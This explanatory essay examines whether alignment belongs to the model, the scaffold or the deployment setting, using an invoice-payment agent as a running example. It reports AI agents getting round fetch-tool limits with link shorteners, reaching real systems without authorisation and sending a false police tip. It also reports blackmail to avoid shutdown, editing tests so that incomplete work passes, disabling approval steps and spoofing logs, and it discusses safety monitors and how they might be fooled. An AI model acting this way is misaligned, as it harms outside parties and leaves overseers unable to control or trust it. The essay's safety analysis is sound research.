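Some failures can't be traced to any single model. In the three-reviewer example, every reviewer would reject the invoice, but the scaffold approves it because it combines their votes on each condition separately. Each reviewer's verdict was sensible, so retraining one would be the wrong fix. The company needs a different voting rule, or a person to check invoices that every reviewer would reject.

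Aligning the wider system means deciding who sets the goals, who may stop the work and who answers for the result. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares three broad designs by where they place this control. The table adds an invoice example to each.

| Design | Where control sits | Paying invoices | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | The model drafts a schedule and the manager makes the payments | Persuasive or biased advice; people who stop checking |
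| Mixed agents | Partly in the model, partly in the scaffold | The model requests payments and the scaffold enforces limits | Sensitivity to small changes in the scaffold; errors that build up over long tasks |
| Integrated agents | Mostly in the trained model | The model has learned when to pay, when to stop and when to ask | Fewer places where outsiders can inspect or stop it |

Bounded services seem the safest because the software can't act. Bengio and colleagues propose one example, Scientist AI, which would explain the world and state how uncertain it is, and could help guard against more agentic AI. But software can still control what happens through its advice. If the model's payment schedule always puts Harlow first and the manager approves it every Monday without reading it, the outcome is the same as if the model had made the payments. The manager's approval protects the company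 only if the manager has the time and information to refuse, and won't get into trouble for causing a delay.

Integrated agents could handle surprises better, because they would learn from the results of their own actions instead of depending on rules an engineer wrote in advance. But fewer of the important decisions would take place in software that people can read, so a company that wants to change when an integrated agent stops may have no stopping rule to edit.

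Most current agents split control between the model and the scaffold, but the model's share is growing. As developers train models on long tasks with tools, the models learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error. The scaffold then makes fewer of these decisions, even if it looks the same. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it. A company that chose to align the scaffold two years ago could find that the model now makes the decisions it wanted to control.

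### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a case in which all three targets were involved. During tests and internal work, Claude did four kinds of things on the internet that it should not have done:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
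- It got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than some earlier incidents, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems.

The model is part of the explanation. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports Anthropic as saying that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer, which is again the gap between chat and agent work. The set-up also contributed, because the evaluations ran on the live internet, where a form submitted in a test reaches a real office. One such form sent a false murder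 tip to the Philadelphia police. Oversight was also slow, because Anthropic discovered the problems in a review that began in July, so nobody had stopped the actions as they happened.

As an immediate change to the set-up, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents. This was quick and didn't require a new theory of what had gone wrong in the weights, but it protects only the evaluations. Cutting off access for customers would remove much of the reason they use agents.

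The link-shortening cases are direct evidence against relying on permissions alone. The scaffold limited what the fetch tool could do, and Claude got around the limit while still using the tool. Better permissions might have closed that route, but only if someone had anticipated it.

The earlier incidents help separate the model's contribution from the set-up's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, as is usual in such exercises.

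A mistake by the people in charge can't fully explain this behaviour, even though their set-up was misleading and the exercise asked for an attack on a practice target. Anthropic kept the weights the same and edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. But the models only ever tried to solve the exercise, and sometimes they tried to stop. The aim came from the instructions, and the model lacked enough restraint in how it pursued that aim.

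In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

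After the first of these incidents, Anthropic also added a check between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to the external monitor that Li and Zhao recommend, but the classifier has to judge behaviour as well as compare an action with a list of permissions, so a clever enough workaround might deceive it.

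### Does the choice depend on metaphysics?

For someone trying to prevent harm, it mostly doesn't matter whether the goal belongs to the model or to the whole system. The company with the forged invoice needs to know which change would prevent the next loss, what the change would cost and how long it would last, and it can find out by experiment. An interpretationist and an organisational theorist would disagree about whether the invoice agent has a goal, but they could run the same trial of a new payment rule and accept the same result.

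The best place to intervene may also be a different part of the system from the one that caused the problem. Anthropic traced much of Claude's behaviour on websites to its training and responded by cutting off internet access. Similarly, a company that suspects its model of favouring Harlow can rotate the order of payments without first establishing whether any favouritism comes from the weights or from an old note in the memory file.

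Some of the disagreement is about words. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* defines alignment as a property of the model and calls permissions and monitoring "safety engineering". Li and Zhao apply "alignment" to an action in its setting. A company could therefore make safe payments with a model that is misaligned in the first sense, and each harmless payment might still count as aligned in the second.

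The difference between a habit and a goal still matters, and we can test for it without settling what goals are. If the agent only had a habit of favouring Harlow, taking Harlow off the supplier list would end it, but if the agent had the goal of sending Harlow business, people would have to change whatever gives it that goal. Claude's use of link shorteners looks more like the pursuit of a goal, though the goal was probably just to finish the assigned task. Removing that goal would make the agent useless. Developers would instead have to train the model to treat a restriction as a reason to stop or ask, and people would have to check that it does so with restrictions it hasn't seen before.

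Ontological emergence would matter in practice because a goal with powers of its own might persist after people had corrected every part of the system and every connection between the parts. There is no sign of this in software, whose behaviour engineers can in principle replay from a complete record.

Theories of goals matter more to what we might owe an agent. If the invoice agent had interests of its own, which it lacks on the organisational view, retraining it or wiping its memory might need a justification beyond the company's convenience.

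What gets aligned often depends on who is doing the aligning. A company that rents a model usually can't change the model's values, and it has to set permissions without being able to inspect the model's training. The developer can't see every customer's payment limits or know whether the manager reads the reports, so it has to train the model for scaffolds it has never seen.

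## What does testing a model show about the agent built on it?

Developers test a model before most of the agents built on it exist. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent's model describes 1,000 suspicious invoices to it and asks what it would do. In 990 cases, the model answers that it would query the supplier. The company connects the model to a payment tool because of this score, assuming that the model's written answers are a good guide to how the agent will handle invoices.

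A model's test results may not predict how an agent built on it will behave. The same model may act differently once it has tools, a memory file and a long record of its own work. The situation may also differ from the test. An agent that processes real invoices receives them in the middle of other jobs, and a forged one doesn't come with a description that makes it sound suspicious.

### The same weights in two clinics

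Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the model's weights, and S is the scaffold, which includes the prompt, memory, tools and user interface. C is the deployment context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight, not the text the model receives.

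They illustrate the formula with two medical advice systems that have identical weights. A doctor asks both whether two drugs interact. One system passes the question to the model and returns the first answer. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before recommending anything.

1. Any test of M alone gives the two systems the same score, because M is the same.
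2. The systems behave differently. One answers the question, and the other won't commit itself until it has the missing details.
3. So the score can't tell the doctor which behaviour to expect. In statistical terms, the behaviour isn't identifiable from the test.

Nobody can test M alone, because a model outputs nothing until someone gives it text. Every test has some scaffold S₀, even if it is only a bare question, and some deployment context C₀. The tester measures f(M, S₀, C₀), while the company wants to know f(M, S₁, C₁). The clinical example proves that these can differ, but not by how much or how often. If f barely changed with S, model tests would be a good guide in practice, but how much it changes has to be measured by experiment.

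### What popular benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what 16 existing benchmarks measure. Two trained coders read the documentation and scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight qualities, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers. τ-bench scored 1 for users' control over how the model works, and the other 15 scored 0.

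Realistic data didn't fix this. WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations, but it scores a single response to each.

The coders agreed closely, so the scores on the eight qualities are probably sound. But those qualities come from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different list would have given different results. Some of the 16 benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, are exams in knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't be expected to test how well a model helps users check its answers. None of the 16 tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request, although other benchmarks do. The audit is good evidence that popular benchmarks neglect the user's side of the work, but it provides little evidence about how well the field tests agents for dangerous behaviour.

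### One scaffold, three models

To test whether the scaffold matters, the researchers gave three models 15 questions on medicine, law and technology under four system prompts. One prompt was plain. The other three told the model, respectively, to clear up ambiguities first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence and assumptions. Coders who didn't know which prompt a model had received scored each of the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2.

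The table gives the average scores for helping users to check answers, on the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Each figure is an average of only 12 transcripts, with one run per question. That is enough to support the Claude result, because all 12 of its answers got the top score, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true rate of top scores were three in four. It is also enough to show that GPT-4o didn't improve as much as Claude, but not that the prompt had no effect on GPT-4o, since a real rise of half a point could have gone unnoticed. Llama's scores seem to have fallen, but the differences between its four prompts weren't statistically significant.

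The GPT-4o result is also puzzling because it differs from an illustration in the paper, separate from the blinded test. There, GPT-4o receives the same kind of prompt and states its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check them, and the researchers rate the answer 2. The flat score may therefore depend on the questions or on how the prompt was delivered, as well as on the model.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, at least for these questions. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because the four scaffolds were only system prompts, without tools, memory or a loop, and because stating assumptions is very different from pursuing a goal.

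Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that evidence from a simpler level of testing gives only an upper bound for claims about a system in use, but their own results count against this. A tester who saw Claude score 0.42 with the plain prompt would have underestimated what it did with a better one. Gertler and colleagues cite a more serious case from preliminary experiments by OpenAI. Its models' measured tendency to attack computers outside the scope of a task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in a production scaffold with its system prompt instead of the research set-up. This is a developer's figure for one evaluation, but it shows that a test with a bare scaffold can make an agent look far more dangerous than the product, just as a chat test can make it look safer.

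### A questionnaire is not a job

Many tests of models' values, like the 1,000 questions about invoices, describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) quotes an item that casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Mazeika and colleagues' test, which makes models choose between outcomes, is also a questionnaire in this sense.

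Using a model's questionnaire answers to judge an agent built on it requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour carries over from test situations to real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first and describe four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent.

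- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell the model that the company will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it would. An agent would find the news in one line of an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have to work out what it meant. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, so such a large change of input could easily matter.
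- **Outputs.** The questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its own course of action out of small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interactions.** A questionnaire ends after one answer, whereas an agent sees the results of what it did and adjusts. Long exchanges also give an attacker more chances. One method that gradually escalates a conversation overcame GPT-4's training in 56% of attempts.
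- **Processing.** A scaffold can prompt the model to plan, remember and reconsider. In one study, a simple scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The puzzle result shows that scaffolds matter, but like several others they cite, it concerns ability, and a model that gets better at arithmetic hasn't necessarily become more willing to do harm. Better evidence comes from experiments that give the same harmful request to a model in chat and to an agent built on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused in chat often carried out the request as agents, without any trick to get round their training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser. Zhou and Ackerman's competition is further evidence, since how highly models ranked causes in a questionnaire hardly affected how well they wrote.

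Questionnaires also rely on self-knowledge. Someone who says they would hand in a lost wallet may mean it and still keep the wallet. A model could be wrong about itself in the same way, because writing a plausible answer about an action is a different task from choosing an action in the middle of a job.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether scaffold-generalisation holds. They conclude that a questionnaire may be a fair test of how a chatbot behaves in chat, but that someone who wants to use it to certify an agent should first show that the answers match what agents do.

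### The same gap in training

They find a parallel problem in alignment training. In most of the standard methods, people or other models compare two short answers to a short prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers hope that the preference will still hold when the model is using a browser on a task that takes a week. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, agents built on models from all the leading developers used blackmail to avoid shutdown, in up to 96% of cases, although their users had asked for nothing harmful.

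Developers can instead train the model inside a scaffold, but their customers will build different ones. Realistic agent tasks also cost more to run, and it is harder to judge whether the model behaved well in them.

The gap is sometimes narrower than this suggests. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' small set of advice conversations, which contained no tools or actions, reduced misbehaviour in agent tests. A tester can't assume either way about whether training has carried over to the agent.

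### What every agent on the model shares

A defender of model tests can reply that thousands of agents may run on the same weights, so one test covers a component they all share. Testing each agent separately would cost far more, and different developers' results would be hard to compare. There is also evidence that scaffolds often matter less than the argument from B = f(M, S, C) might suggest. Gringras found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, mentions that an agent with a deliberately minimal scaffold reportedly solved about 74% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard programming test. With so little scaffolding, most of that result must come from the model.

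Model tests are better at ruling a model out than at clearing it for use. If a model writes working malware on request, everyone who builds an agent on it has to allow for that, even if a scaffold could block the output. A refusal is weaker evidence, since it shows only how the model responds to one of countless possible prompts.

Limits on a model's ability also tend to carry over to the agent. Adding a memory file won't turn a model that knows no chemistry into a chemist. But a scaffold can improve performance a lot. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o solved 6.7% of hard tasks in a general-purpose scaffold and 21.5% in one built for the job.

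Averages are less useful to a company that will run only one combination, because they can hide large effects in opposite directions, as they did in Gringras's sycophancy results and in the two-by-two table of invoice agents.

A tester also has to know which decisions in the test the model made. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a map that assigns each important decision, such as whether to retry or when to submit, to the model or to the scaffold. If the scaffold always retries a failed payment, eventual success is no evidence that the model is persistent. The paper reports that τ-bench scores differed by 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the scaffolds supplied with the benchmark. Quoting one of those scores as a fact about the model would therefore attribute some of the scaffold's effect to the model.

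### Testing the agent that will run

The obvious remedy is to test the whole configuration, as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) did. Its agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. The study varied the information the agents received, how they reasoned, how strongly the prompt told them to check their work, their time limit and their model. It ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks.

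In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the same task in some runs but not in others. Even among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between combinations explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs of the same combination.

Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If combinations explain a share *r* of the variation in single runs, the standard formula for the average of *k* runs is

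share explained = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.46 and *k* = 5, this gives 2.30 / 2.84, or about 81%. That fits the researchers' advice to use about five runs when comparing configurations, and it is a reason to be cautious about tests that run each question only once.

Five runs are far too few to find rare failures. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice once in every 1,000 attempts, five runs will show no failure 99.5% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and would need to start again after any change that might affect the rate. Few companies will do this for every update to a system prompt.

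Findings about what most affects an agent's score may not hold when the agent uses a different model. The information given to the agent had the largest effect with the main group of models, but the time limit mattered most with Claude Sonnet 5. More time made the smallest model more likely to finish but lowered its average score, perhaps because it let the model persist with a bad approach until it had something to submit.

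Some behaviour also changes with the tools available and hardly at all with the prompt. In two of the models, the share of runs that checked an answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22% under the strictest instruction to verify. Adding a tool that scored the agent's answer roughly tripled the share, whatever the prompt. A company could therefore badly misjudge how careful its agent is if it tests the agent without a checking tool that the agent will have in use, or with one that it won't.

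### Recording the scaffold

If nobody can test every configuration, people at least need to know which ones others have tested. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record that names the model and describes eight parts of the scaffold. The table shows this record for the invoice agent.

| Part of the scaffold | What the record describes | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task and when it stops | Stops after 20 turns |
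| Context and memory | What the model receives and what the scaffold keeps | Loads the last month of notes |
| Tools and actions | What the agent can do | Reads invoices, requests payments |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | "Pay every valid invoice on time" |
| Sandboxing | What the software can reach at all | The invoice database and one bank |
| Permissions | What needs approval | Any payment above £5,000 |
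| Verification and logs | How the system checks and records the work | Confirms that the money arrived |
| Runtime | Retries, time limits and recovery from crashes | Retries a failed payment once |

The record lists sandboxing and permissions separately, instead of grouping them as "security controls", because either can fail without the other. An agent can make an unauthorised payment without leaving its sandbox, and even a strict approval rule won't stop a program that has escaped.

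A description written at release can soon be out of date, especially when agents edit their own tools and settings. The proposal therefore also covers which parts may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes during the run, and the state at the end. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval requirement for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own, but together they remove most of the protection.

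An agent might also falsify the record. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, investigators found small spoofed passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where the recorded commands weren't the ones the agent had run. The record has to be somewhere the agent can't write to, and people have to compare it with independent observations. Even then, nobody can be sure the record is complete, as Gertler and colleagues accept.

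*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that reports include similar details and distinguish what the agent attempted, what it technically completed, what complied with policy and what someone outside the system verified. For one invoice, these could be a payment request, a transfer, a transfer within the policy's limit, and the supplier's confirmation that the money arrived.

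This lets a company see, for example, that the published result came from an agent with an approval step that its own agent lacks, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave in a new scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest limiting the claim in the same way, by replacing "This model is aligned" with "this model, in this scaffold and deployment context, got these scores on these qualities".

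### Looking for what stays constant

A company that needs to know how its own agent behaves can test that agent, which is one point of f(M, S, C). The model's developer has a harder problem because it needs to know how behaviour varies across every scaffold that customers might build. It can't test them all, but it can deliberately vary the scaffold and look for behaviour that stays the same.

Suppose the developer tests the model in 20 scaffolds, with different prompts, tools, memory rules and stopping rules, and it favours large suppliers in 19 of them. That is good evidence of a tendency in the weights, and a customer with a similar 21st scaffold should expect the same tendency. If it appears in only three, the developer should look at what those three have in common. Separate results for each scaffold are therefore more useful than a single average.

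Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend checking the test itself on models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly, like those in the hidden-objective audits. If a test for fraud can't pick out, across a range of scaffolds, a model known to commit fraud, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that it won't commit fraud.

Testing a model in many different scaffolds can still miss misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when the prompt resembled their training, and 20 ordinary office scaffolds might never include such a cue. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in all 20. More realistic tests help with this, but they can also be more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young thought in March 2026 that test environments could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous. Claude later reached real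 websites and computer systems during evaluations, which shows how much that depends on keeping the environment closed.

### Separate rules for models and systems

The EU's AI Act treats the model and the system as different things. A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The model's provider must document it, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and deal with serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

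The Act's main duties for systems depend on what people use the systems for. Gertler and colleagues point out that Article 11 requires technical documentation of high-risk systems, including how their components fit together, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. But these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, 2 August 2028.

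For the next year, the Commission can inspect the model inside an agent, but the requirement to document and log a high-risk agent as a whole will not yet apply. Even when it does, many agents will fall outside it. For example, paying a company's invoices is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, so the law may never require anyone to document the combination of model, prompt and payment tool that sends the money. According to Gertler and colleagues, neither the Act nor the other AI laws they examined prescribe a common record of the scaffold.

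### Low risk, but for which reason?

Developers face the same problem when they argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into separate claims. Some concern what the models can do, especially whether they have strong abilities that testers haven't seen. Others concern whether the models are misaligned, either pervasively or only in certain contexts, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

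The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without running new tests on the models. They took on the work before Anthropic announced an update on independent evaluators, and had less access to information than the update describes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

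The capability claims in Anthropic's case are the easiest to extend from the model to the agent. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan in any scaffold that people are likely to build, nobody needs to know what it would choose to do in each one. Once a model can carry out such a plan, its choices matter, and model tests predict choices least reliably. The capability argument also has to allow for better scaffolds, and it may not hold at all for a new model.

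METR has moved away from testing one model at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that, for risks from misalignment, regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. An assessor inside the company can examine the agents at work, along with their permissions and the people who are supposed to be watching them.
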